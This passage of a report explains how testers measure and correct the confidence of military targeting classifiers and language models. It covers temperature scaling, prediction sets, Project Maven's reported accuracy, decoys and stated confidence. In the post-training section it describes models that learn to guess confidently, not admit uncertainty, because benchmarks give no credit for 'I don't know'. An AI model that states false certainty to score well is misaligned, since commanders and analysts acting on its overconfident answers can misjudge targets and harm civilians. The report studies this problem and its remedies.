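Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence by dividing the raw scores by one number, the temperature *T*, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it. With *T* = 2, the scores of 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the share for "launcher" falls from 0.84 to 0.63. "Launcher" still has the highest score, so the label and the classifier's accuracy do not change.

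Testers choose *T* by searching for the value that gives the lowest log loss on labelled images that the developers kept out of training. The search takes a fraction of a second. They should then measure the calibration error on other images, since the correction will look better than it is on the images they used to fit it. Minderer and colleagues, for example, fitted temperatures on 20 percent of a standard test set and reported results for the other 80 percent.

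Suppose that each of the 1,000 detections in the example is a yes-or-no classification, such as whether an object is a launcher. Dividing the scores by *T* then divides the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by *T*. With *T* = 2, a confidence of 0.95 falls to about 0.81, because its log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.47. The best-fitting temperature for these data is about 2.2, but 2 keeps the arithmetic simple.

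| Original confidence | After dividing by 2 | Share right | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.813 | 0.80 | 0.013 |
| 0.75 | 0.634 | 0.60 | 0.034 |
| 0.55 | 0.525 | 0.50 | 0.025 |

The correction lowers the expected calibration error from 0.13 to about 0.02 and the Brier score from 0.221 to about 0.203. If the force's threshold for a strike is 0.90, 500 detections pass it before the correction, and 100 of those are wrong. Afterward, none pass. Even before the correction, the classifier alone did not provide the certainty that the threshold requires, so the staff need other evidence before they strike.

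Results on real data are often as good as in this example. Guo and colleagues reported these expected calibration errors, in percent:

| Network and data | Before | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet with 110 layers, photographs in 100 categories | 16.53 | 1.26 |
| ResNet with 50 layers, 200 species of birds | 9.19 | 1.85 |
| ResNet with 152 layers, photographs in 1,000 categories | 5.48 | 1.86 |
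| ResNet with 50 layers, 196 types of cars | 4.30 | 2.35 |
| Text network, news articles on 8 topics | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The news classifier was already well calibrated, and the correction made it very slightly worse. A more flexible method, with a separate weight for every pair of categories, raised the first network's calibration error from 16.53 to 25.49 percent because it fitted chance patterns in the small sample. Military testers may have few labelled images of the equipment they care about, which is a good reason to prefer the method with only one number to fit.

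Calibration is fairly easy to correct after training, so it is seldom worth giving up much accuracy for it. Minderer and colleagues compared two models in a setting where users can refer doubtful images to a person for a fixed penalty. One model had an error rate lower by 8 percentage points, and the other a calibration error lower by 0.9 points. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty even when users referred up to 70 percent of the images. The researchers add that real penalties are more complicated, which is certainly true when one kind of mistake kills civilians. Even so, temperature scaling adjusts only the classifier's confidence, so it can't correct the label of a launcher misidentified as a truck.

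### Sets of possible labels

A short list of possible labels is sometimes more useful to a reviewer than a single label with a confidence score. Conformal prediction can produce such lists, called prediction sets, for any classifier, even a badly calibrated one. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) summarises an Army workshop where the computer scientist Aaron Roth explained the method.

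The user first chooses how often the set should contain the true label, for example 95 percent of the time. Testers then score how badly a label fits an image. A simple choice is 1 minus the share that softmax gives the label. They compute this score for the correct label of each of a group of labelled images that the developers kept out of training, and find the value that 95 percent of the scores do not exceed. With 1,000 images, they sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 951st, which includes a small adjustment for sample size.

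If that value is 0.90, the software lists every label with a share of at least 0.10 for a new image. If the shares are 0.84 for launcher, 0.11 for truck and 0.04 for radar, the set is "launcher or truck". A blurred image with shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 produces a set with all three labels, so the analyst can see that the software ruled none of them out. For a clear image in which "launcher" has a share of 0.97, the set contains only that label.

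If new images come from the same source as the calibration images, at least 95 percent of the sets will contain the true label on average. This average is taken over all images, and Roth warned that a group making up less than 5 percent of the cases could have no coverage at all. If 40 of 1,000 vehicles are ambulances, for example, the sets could miss the true label for every ambulance and still contain it for 96 percent of the vehicles.

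The guarantee also does not apply separately to the sets that look most useful. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 objects receive a set containing only "launcher". At 95 percent coverage, about 50 of the 1,000 sets can miss the true label, and all of those misses could be among the 100. Half of the objects labelled only "launcher" would then be something else. Staff who want 95 percent certainty about the objects they may strike have to measure how often those particular sets are right.

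Testers can calibrate separately for each important group, but groups can overlap, as when an ambulance drives through snow. Roth presented newer methods that aim for the chosen coverage in each listed group, even when the groups overlap. Some of these methods can also tolerate unexpected changes in the data by adjusting as new examples come in, but they need the true label of each example to do so. A delivery company can learn the label the same day, whereas a targeting staff may wait weeks to find out what was under a tarpaulin, or never find out.

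The ordinary version of the method has no such adjustment and depends entirely on new images resembling the calibration images. Like the classifier, it cannot output a label that is not on the developers' list.

### A new sensor and a new angle

The best-known military example of distribution shift is a test that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described in 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental program did well at finding one surface-to-surface missile when the sensor viewed the ground obliquely. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson estimated that the program was right about 25 percent of the time, although its confidence was 90 percent.

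He did not say how many images the test used or how the program calculated its confidence. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell from his account how much each change contributed. But the gap of 65 percentage points is so large that a more careful estimate would hardly change the lesson.

Suppose the testers had corrected the program beforehand with the temperature of 2 from the earlier example. This would have halved the log-odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A confidence of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, would have become odds of 3 to 1, or a confidence of 0.75. That is still three times the actual success rate of 0.25, so in 100 detections the staff would expect 25 mistakes and get 75.

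A higher temperature would not solve the problem either. In a yes-or-no classifier, confidence approaches 0.50 as the temperature rises but never falls below it, so no temperature can bring 0.90 down to 0.25. With more categories, confidence can fall further, but only as the classifier gets closer to assigning every label the same probability. The testers would also need to know the accuracy in the new conditions to choose the temperature, and if they knew that, they would not be relying on the program's figure.

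Simpson attributed the failure to unsuitable training data, not the algorithm. That explains the low accuracy better than it explains why confidence stayed so high. The usual training method increases a classifier's confidence on images like those it has seen but does not train it to detect unfamiliar ones. A separate check for unfamiliar images would help, and so would more varied training data, but such data are hard to get. As Defense One points out, developers of self-driving cars can film pedestrians from every side, but armed forces have few pictures of an enemy's missiles from unusual angles. Some developers fill the gap with synthetic images, which help only to the extent that they reproduce what the real sensor would record.

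Research on everyday photographs is more encouraging. Minderer and colleagues tested models on images that had been blurred, pixelated or otherwise degraded at five levels of severity. Accuracy and calibration generally got worse with each level, but more slowly in the newest designs, and larger models held up better than small ones. Models that did better on ordinary photographs mostly also did better on drawings, sculptures and other unusual versions of the same objects. A test in familiar conditions can therefore help a buyer choose a model, but it can't show how large the error will be in other conditions. Blurring a photograph of a dog is also a much milder change than moving from an oblique view to a vertical one with a different sensor.

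Differences between kinds of sensor are especially large. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Maven also uses radar and infrared observations, which help it detect objects through clouds. A radar image records reflected radio waves, so the bright parts of a vehicle change with the radar's angle. An infrared image records heat, so a tank with a warm engine looks different from the same tank after a cold night. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes ordinary temperature scaling as a method for a single domain, meaning data from one source or set of conditions. A force that uses three sensors in two climates may have six domains and would need labelled images from each.

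A quick check in the new conditions can catch a large failure. If staff had checked 20 of the program's detections at a confidence of 0.90 against a better source, they would have expected about 18 to be right and found about five. Smaller gaps take more checks to find. Staff would need at least 100 to tell a success rate of 80 percent from one of 90 percent.

### Maven's published accuracy

The most widely quoted figures on Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, and Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

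Newer accounts draw mainly on Manson's research. She told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of her book, gives an earlier success rate of 70 percent in Afghanistan. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly in snow and on tanks that had lost their turrets, and detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 percent.

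| Conditions | Reported rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, published 2024 | About 60% (analysts 84%) | Air Force Times, citing Bloomberg |
| Bad weather or poor visibility, published 2024 | Below 30% | Air Force Times, citing Bloomberg |
| Afghanistan | 70% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10–30% | The Wire China |

These figures establish the direction and rough size of the change fairly well, since a fall of half or more appears in several settings, but they do not support a precise comparison. "Identified objects 60 percent of the time" probably means that Maven found and correctly labelled 60 percent of the objects present, but it could mean that 60 percent of its labels were right. The previous section showed that these two percentages can differ widely. The figures also combine different algorithms, dates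 and types of object. The accounts from 2026 draw on the same journalist's research, so they do not independently confirm each other.

The comparison with human analysts also needs some care. Manson reports that the project had trouble establishing how accurate people were, and that its staff considered the comparison unfair because an algorithm can search far more ground than any person and then leave the checking to people. Algorithms sometimes did better than people even on the same video. *Point, click, destroy* describes a strike that US forces were about to launch when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him, and when the team later tried Maven on the same video, it took less than one second.

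Searching more ground also produces more false alarms. The same review reports that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false detections, and a cell that reached the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would need a full hour just to dismiss them.

None of the published figures includes Maven's confidence, so they cannot show whether Maven is calibrated. A classifier that is right 60 percent of the time may be a useful assistant if its average confidence is 0.60, but it would be dangerous if its average confidence were 0.95. A commander most needs to know what share of high-confidence detections are right in the current theatre, and the Pentagon has not published that figure in any of these accounts.

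Maven has almost certainly improved since 2024. CSIS writes that its performance has improved dramatically "by all accounts", but gives no accuracy rate. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025), then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, reported that the delay in running the models had fallen by 80 percent in a year. He called the ability to tell combatants from non-combatants vital, and then proposed to judge the year by "how quickly you're running inference", or how fast the models produce results. Speed is useful, but it does not measure how accurately the models distinguish combatants from non-combatants.

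Retraining can restore much of the performance that a classifier loses in new conditions. In Ukraine, the project collected satellite images of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, its suppliers retrained their algorithms, and the scores began to recover. Manson stresses that this took time, which a force may not have in the first days of a war. A single algorithm might require 10,000 accurately labelled images. Whitworth described a newer system for troops in the field that can train a model for a particular need in hours or days, where it once took months. Each retrained model is a new classifier, so the temperature fitted to the old one no longer applies. If developers train on every new image, testers will have none left for measuring the new model's confidence.

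Advance preparation has had mixed results. In 2023 the US military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships, and it has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that an algorithm can recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China that accuracy at sea is still "not where anyone would want it to be". Some drone boats have only one camera, and a splash of sea water on the lens can make the algorithm lose track of a ship.

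### Camouflage, decoys and unfamiliar objects

Besides snow and jungle, a classifier has to cope with an enemy trying to fool it, most simply by hiding. Ihor Matviyuk, director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian maker of partly autonomous drones, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate, and it concerns drones at the front, not Maven. The newspaper cites the Pentagon's figures in support, but those concern weather and visibility. Matviyuk considers automatic targeting effective in large offensives against targets in the open.

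Calibration compares a classifier's confidence with its results only for the objects it has detected. An object hidden under a camouflage net isn't detected, so it gets no confidence score. A perfectly calibrated classifier may therefore miss half the launchers in an area. To find out how many it misses, testers have to hide some vehicles themselves and count how many the classifier finds.

Decoys can make a classifier overconfident. Suppose it marks 100 objects as launchers with a confidence of 0.95, and 95 of them are. The enemy then puts out 95 inflatable launchers that look real enough from above to receive the same label and confidence. The classifier now marks 195 objects, of which 95 are real, so its success rate falls to 49 percent even though the images of real launchers have not changed. Recalibrating with a new temperature would help only until the enemy changed the number of decoys.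 A second sensor would have to detect something the decoys lack, such as engine heat.

Other objects mislead a classifier only because its developers never planned for them. The early Maven algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia and took rocks for buildings in Afghanistan, according to *Point, click, destroy*. *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with Manson, gives another reason the first users gave up on the software. The software analysed each frame of video separately, so the box around an object flickered on and off as the algorithm detected it in one frame and lost it in the next. The flickering at least showed analysts that a detection was unstable, whereas a steady box around a cloud would have given them no sign of a problem.

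Developers can add a check that flags unfamiliar images and sends them to a person. The easiest check is to reject images with low confidence, but it would have missed the Air Force program's errors because the program was 90 percent confident in its wrong answers. Another check uses the raw scores before softmax, which discards their overall level and keeps only the differences between them. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 give the top label a confidence of 0.84, and so do scores of −7, −9 and −10, even though every label fits the image much worse in the second case. The check can add up the exponentials of the raw scores and flag any image whose total is much lower than normal for familiar objects.

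Such checks also make errors. Suppose 200 of 10,000 detections show something that the developers never included. A check that catches 80 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the familiar objects will send analysts 650 images, 160 of them unfamiliar and 490 ordinary. The other 40 unfamiliar objects will go through with military labels. Testers can lower that number by making the check stricter, but analysts will then have more images to review. The 80 percent estimate also depends on which strange objects the testers included. If they used buses and tractors, it may not hold for a tank without a turret or a decoy that an enemy has built to resemble a launcher.

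## Getting a confidence from a language model

A classifier gives testers a confidence with every detection. A language model that writes "the building is an ammunition store" doesn't attach a confidence to the claim, so someone has to construct one. They can use the probabilities the model computed while writing, ask the model to write a figure for how sure it is, or repeat the question and count how often the model gives the same answer. These methods can give very different results for the same answer, so a staff officer who hears that the model is 85 percent confident needs to ask which method produced the figure.

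### Why a language model has no single score

A language model divides its probability among pieces of text rather than among a fixed list of labels like a classifier's. As the convoy example showed, the probability of one sentence is neither the probability that the model will make the claim it expresses nor the probability that the claim is true.

An image classifier normally gives the same label every time it processes the same image, but a language model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish two quantities that are the same for an ordinary image classifier: the probability that one particular answer is right, and the share of right answers the model would give if asked the same question many times.

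Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60 of 100 attempts. A confidence of 0.60 matches its accuracy on that question. But each answer is either right or wrong, so the average squared error, or Brier score, is still 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. All of that error comes from the randomness of the answers. A tester who compares two models by their Brier scores on single answers is therefore partly measuring how much their answers vary. How often a model is right on a type of question matters to a headquarters choosing a model for that type, but an analyst with one answer on the screen needs to know whether that answer is right.

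### Token probabilities

The oldest method uses the product of the token probabilities as the confidence. It needs almost no extra computation, because the model already computes these probabilities, but the supplier has to give users access to them. Long answers get very low scores. For example, 20 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of 0.12. To compare answers of different lengths, testers often take the geometric mean, which here is the 20th root of the product and equals 0.9.

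The average can hide a low probability on the one word that matters. Suppose each word in the sentence "The building at the northern edge of the village is a school" is one token, with a probability of 0.40 for "school" and 0.99 for each of the other eleven words. The geometric mean is about 0.92, although the probability that the model would write a word other than "school" was 0.60.

Testers can avoid this by offering lettered options, such as A for military and B for civilian, and reading the probability of the letter. The language model then works much like a classifier. But many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes the letter's probability almost useless as a measure of confidence. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, sampled 64 answers per question from three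 sizes of the Qwen3 model. Depending on the model and the task, the final token had a probability above 0.99 in between 95 and nearly 100 percent of the answers, whether or not the answer was right.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to the opposite answer. The model's answer flipped in 92 to 100 percent of cases, and the probability it assigned to that answer stayed extremely close to 1. The final token therefore only repeats the conclusion of the text before it. A probability of 0.99 next to "A: military" shows that the letter matches the reasoning, but the reasoning may be wrong.

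A more promising method reads the network's internal activity instead of its output. Testers train a small model, called a probe, to use the activity a question produces to predict how often the language model will answer that question correctly. Running a probe takes less computation than generating a single token. In tests by Yang and colleagues on seven sets of questions, probes were generally the best-calibrated method for two of three models. On trivia questions, for example, a probe had a Brier score of 0.12 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.25 for the model's stated confidence. But a probe requires questions with known answers. It also requires access to the model's internal activity, which customers who rent a model over a network usually don't have.

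### Stated confidence

A stated confidence is a probability that a language model writes in its answer. Anyone can get one by adding a request such as "give the probability, from 0 to 100, that your answer is correct". This works with any supplier's model, so military users will probably see this kind of confidence most often. It usually adds only a few tokens, although a reasoning model may write at length before giving the number.

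Some results are encouraging. *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) tested 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on 4,515 multiple-choice questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. Each model answered every question under three versions of the instructions, for a total of 270,900 answers, and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Answers given with the highest confidence were right more than 90 percent of the time, and accuracy fell steadily as the models reported more uncertainty. A teacher could use these ratings to decide which answers to check first.

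The 90 percent figure is less impressive for the best models, since two of them answered more than 94 percent of all questions correctly. The steady fall in accuracy is better evidence that the stated confidence carries information. The exams are also public, so the models may have seen some of the questions in training. Every question has one official answer among four or five options, which is seldom true of intelligence questions.

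Stated confidence has done much worse on questions of judgement. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had eight models rate texts on 14 qualities, such as politeness and formality. A rating counted as right if it was close enough to the rating people gave. GPT-5-mini came closest to ranking the texts as people did, but its expected calibration error was 0.47. The error was 0.34 for GPT-5-nano, 0.40 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.52 for Qwen3.5-Flash.

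The same researchers showed how a confidence filter can make results worse. They used GPT-5-nano to classify about 4,000 sentences from meetings of the US central bank, then estimated how strongly the bank's stance was linked to inflation. The coefficient was 0.086 with labels from human readers and 0.048 with the model's labels. It fell to 0.026 when they kept only the sentences on which the model's confidence was above 90. A headquarters that forwards only a model's most confident findings could distort its picture of the enemy in the same way.

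Calibration also differs greatly between models. Yang and colleagues asked models, before they answered each question, how likely they were to get it right, and compared that estimate with the share of right answers in 100 attempts. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The corrected scores use a curve fitted on questions with known answers, and the last column shows the score that random confidence values would give for Qwen3-8B.

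| Questions | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, corrected | Random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| School mathematics | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

On the two hardest sets of questions, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence was worse than random numbers, while gpt-oss-20b's was good throughout. A good result for one model is not a reason to trust another model's stated confidence, or the same model's on harder questions. The correction helped Qwen3-8B a lot, so its stated confidence did contain some information.

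Stated confidence can also change when the answer does not. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examined a Llama model trained with other researchers' methods to state its confidence. The model gave different figures for answers with the same meaning. Even for one fixed answer, it assigned substantial probability to several figures, so an analyst might see 90 percent on one attempt and 70 percent on the next.

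### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model gives the same answer almost every time, that answer may deserve more trust than one that changes between attempts. Software can measure this consistency by sending the model the same question several times, grouping the answers by meaning and calculating how concentrated they are in a few groups.

Suppose an analyst asks what a building is used for, and the software collects ten differently worded answers from a language model. It goes through them in order, using a second model to judge whether each answer means the same as the first member of an existing group. An answer that matches joins that group, and one that matches none starts a new group.

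| Meaning | Examples of the wording | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammunition store | "an ammunition depot", "it holds artillery shells" | 6 | 0.6 |
| Grain store | "a grain warehouse", "farmers keep wheat there" | 3 | 0.3 |
| Army vehicle workshop | "a repair shop for army trucks" | 1 | 0.1 |

The simplest confidence is the share of the largest group, 0.6. Semantic entropy also takes into account how the remaining answers are spread:

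SE = −Σ *p*ₘ × ln(*p*ₘ)

Here *p*ₘ is the share of answers in group *m*. The sum is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and about 2.30 if they all had different meanings. Yu and colleagues convert the entropy into a confidence with exp(−SE), which gives 0.41 here. Without the grouping, the ten wordings would count as ten different answers, and the confidence would be 0.10.

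The result also depends on how finely the software divides the meanings. If the analyst only needs to know whether the building is military, the ammunition store and the army workshop can be grouped together. The shares are then 0.7 and 0.3, and the entropy-based confidence rises to 0.54. Software that groups by the wrong distinction could report high agreement that the building is a warehouse and miss the disagreement over what is in it.

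None of these figures is yet the probability that the building holds ammunition. To estimate that probability, testers would have to run the method on past questions with known answers. If the model had been right on 90 of 200 questions where six out of ten answers agreed, the appropriate confidence would be 0.45. Ten answers also give only a rough estimate of how often the model would give a particular answer. A model that writes "ammunition store" 60 percent of the time will often write it anywhere from four to eight times in a set of ten answers.

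Agreement between answers is misleading when a model repeats the same mistake. If the only report in its files is five years old and describes a building as an ammunition store, all ten answers may repeat that description. The entropy is then 0 and the confidence is 1, even if a school has since moved into the building. Asking again with the same files measures only how much the answers vary, so it doesn't check whether the report is still accurate.

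In the study by Wang and colleagues, agreement between repeated answers was a worse guide than stated confidence for seven of the eight models. On the same texts, GPT-5-mini had a calibration error of 0.65 with agreement and 0.47 with stated confidence. Disagreement can also mislead, because the cause may be an ambiguous question. If "the building" could refer to either of two buildings, the analyst has to ask a clearer question, because more reports will not resolve the ambiguity.

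This method also requires the most computation of those described here. Generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one, and the software also has to compare them. That is practical for a question an intelligence staff will study for a week, but less so for thousands of short questions a day.

### Post-training and the reward for guessing

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In post-training, they turn it into a useful assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that a grader scores highly.

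Pretraining tends to produce good calibration because it minimises a version of the log loss, which penalises probabilities that are too high or too low. If the model gave too much probability to a whole class of texts, scaling that probability down would reduce the loss, so training tends to remove the error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning but not after.

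The kind of post-training matters. Yaldiz and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on correct answers, with reinforcement learning that gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B in percent. The last row shows a modified method they designed to reduce overconfidence.

| Training | Common-sense questions: accuracy | Calibration error | Detecting unsafe text: accuracy | Calibration error |
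|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 80.5 | 16.8 | 81.8 | 17.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3 | 6.0 | 88.1 | 3.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.8 | 14.8 | 88.8 | 10.7 |
| Modified reinforcement learning | 82.4 | 10.6 | 88.5 | 7.1 |

Reinforcement learning gave the highest accuracy but left the model's confidence near 1 on almost every answer. The model's calibration error fell mainly because it was right more often. The experiment tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the size of the effect may differ in the much larger models that armed forces buy.

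Kalai and colleagues offer a broader explanation for confident errors. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure, and developers compete on these scores. Nine of the ten widely used tests that the researchers reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

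Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. The expected score from answering is then *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The deduction is 3 points for a target of 0.75 and 9 points for a target of 0.9. The cost threshold for a strike uses the same arithmetic, so a military tester could set the penalty from the consequences of a mistake in the task.

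Kalai and colleagues also explain why some errors appear before post-training. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that would let a model infer them. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their analysis predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The purpose of a shed outside a small village is a similar fact, and a model without a current report on the shed can still write a fluent answer about it.

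The guessing argument explains the incentive well, but it does not measure how much of any model's overconfidence comes from test scores, and there are other causes. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites evidence that models trained for conversation are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. Developers have also made progress under the existing tests. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reported significantly fewer hallucinations in GPT-5, though they still occur. A penalty can teach a model to withhold doubtful answers only if the model's computation already distinguishes them from sound ones.

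Developers give buyers little information about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All of the reports included results on dozens of tests, but none included a measure of calibration.

### Training a model for calibration

Developers can reward good calibration directly. In the modified method of Yaldiz and colleagues, training still pushes the model towards full confidence in a correct answer, but after a wrong answer it pushes the probabilities of all the options towards equality. With four options, the probability of the wrong letter moves towards 0.25. As the table above shows, this removed part of the overconfidence with little loss of accuracy, though supervised fine-tuning still had lower calibration error on both tasks.

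Yu and colleagues instead try to make agreement among a model's answers a better sign that they are correct. The model writes eight answers to each question. The reward for a correct answer rises with the number of other answers that agree with it, while the reward for a wrong answer falls. If five of the other seven agree, the reward is 5/7 (0.71) for a correct answer and 2/7 (0.29) for a wrong one. The researchers add this to the ordinary reward for being correct, because on its own it would not encourage the model to find correct answers.

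They trained three models on 10,000 questions and tested them on four sets, three of which came from sources not used in training. The average calibration error fell from 0.17 to 0.11 for Llama, from 0.26 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.20 to 0.13 for Mistral. A rival method that trained stated confidence came close for Qwen and Mistral, at 0.12 and 0.13, but it cut Mistral's accuracy on one set of questions from 42 to 19 percent. With the new method, Mistral's error on web-search questions was still 0.25.

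An armed force can use these methods only if it or its supplier can retrain the model and has enough questions with known answers. Each replacement model needs new training and new tests. A headquarters may have to replace a model for reasons unrelated to its quality, as the Pentagon's order to replace Claude in Maven shows.

### Analysts' probability words

Intelligence reports usually express probabilities in words. Sherman Kent of the CIA tried to standardise these words in the mid-twentieth century. His scale, which *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) reproduces, puts "almost certain" at about 93 percent, give or take 6, and "probable" at about 75 percent, give or take 12. A language model that summarises such reports has to interpret these words and choose its own.

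*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared models with 123 people on 17 probability expressions. GPT-4's estimates differed significantly from people's for 12 of them. GPT-4 and people agreed on "almost certain" and "about even", but their median estimates for "likely" were 15 percentage points apart. According to USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026), chatbots treat "likely" as 80 percent, while people take it to mean 65 percent. A commander with a 75 percent threshold could therefore read "likely" as below the threshold when the model used it for a probability above.

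Newer models come closer to human usage. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models ten times each to put a number on 11 expressions, and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did. Their numbers were somewhat higher, with the largest gap for "possible", which averaged about 51 percent for models and 37 percent for people. People also disagree about that word more than about any other, so analysts would do well to avoid it. When the researchers had models turn a number into a word and the word back into a number, a few did no better than chance.

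These studies used general surveys as their benchmark, not military analysts' interpretations of probability words. Intelligence Community Directive 203 gives US analysts an official standard for those words. The Air Force has yet to settle whether language models meet the directive's wider standards. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence staff asks researchers how to verify that a model's summaries are objective and traceable to their sources.

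*Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) records that US intelligence reports also give the likelihood of an event separately from the analysts' confidence in the sources and reasoning behind that judgement. For example, analysts may judge an attack 60 percent likely based on five independent sources or on one doubtful informant. A commander might act on the estimate in the first case but order more reconnaissance in the second.

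In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (July 2026), Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil tested a similar distinction on nine models. They created 100 artificial forecasts that varied in likelihood and spread. From each forecast they drew 100 probabilities, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, and showed them to the models as predictions about floods, cancer, gambling and other subjects. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty. The test measured whether a model's words matched the numbers it was given, not whether its own answers were right.

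GPT-5.4 chose the same phrases every time it saw the same forecast. It scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood, and its phrases were close to the numerical ranges experts assign to them. It scored only 0.37 for uncertainty, and no model scored above 0.40. Giving the models the correct summary figures did not improve the scores, so the difficulty seems to lie in choosing the words rather than working out the figures.

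The low score somewhat exaggerates the problem. Measuring uncertainty by the variance of the forecasts raises it to 0.57. The scoring also penalises a model that leaves some phrases unused, and even the widest forecasts had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so a careful person might also have avoided "completely uncertain". For military use, the result supports letting a model like GPT-5.4 put a known probability into words, but not letting it describe how solid the evidence is. Staff should judge that from the sources themselves.

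### Which classifier methods carry over

The measures from the previous section still apply to a language model whenever testers have a confidence and can mark the answer right or wrong, but the amount of work needed to get the confidence and mark the answer is different.

| | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outputs | Fixed list of labels | Any text |
| Same input twice | Same label and score | Answer and confidence may change |
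| Source of confidence | Softmax score | Token probabilities, a probe, stated confidence or agreement |
| Marking an output | Compare it with the true label | Possible for one claim, harder for a summary, often impossible for a plan |
| Correcting confidence | Fit a temperature for each set of conditions | Fit a correction for each model, method, prompt and type of question |

Corrections carry over fairly well to a language model's stated confidence. Wang and colleagues used Platt scaling to reduce the calibration error of a small DeepSeek model's stated confidence from 0.39 to 0.03. But the corrected values bunched around the model's average accuracy, so they were little help in choosing which answers to check. Temperature scaling, which fits one parameter instead of two, kept the values further apart but left an error of 0.28.

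Staff can make a language model easier to test by asking closed questions. A tester can check the answer to "Does any report from the past month mention civilians in this building?" and score the model on 500 such questions. An open request for a summary produces many claims at once. If a summary contains 20 claims, each with a 95 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is only 36 percent. A single confidence for the whole summary would also not cover omissions, because a missing report has no sentence to attach a number to.

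### Plans and forecasts of enemy intent

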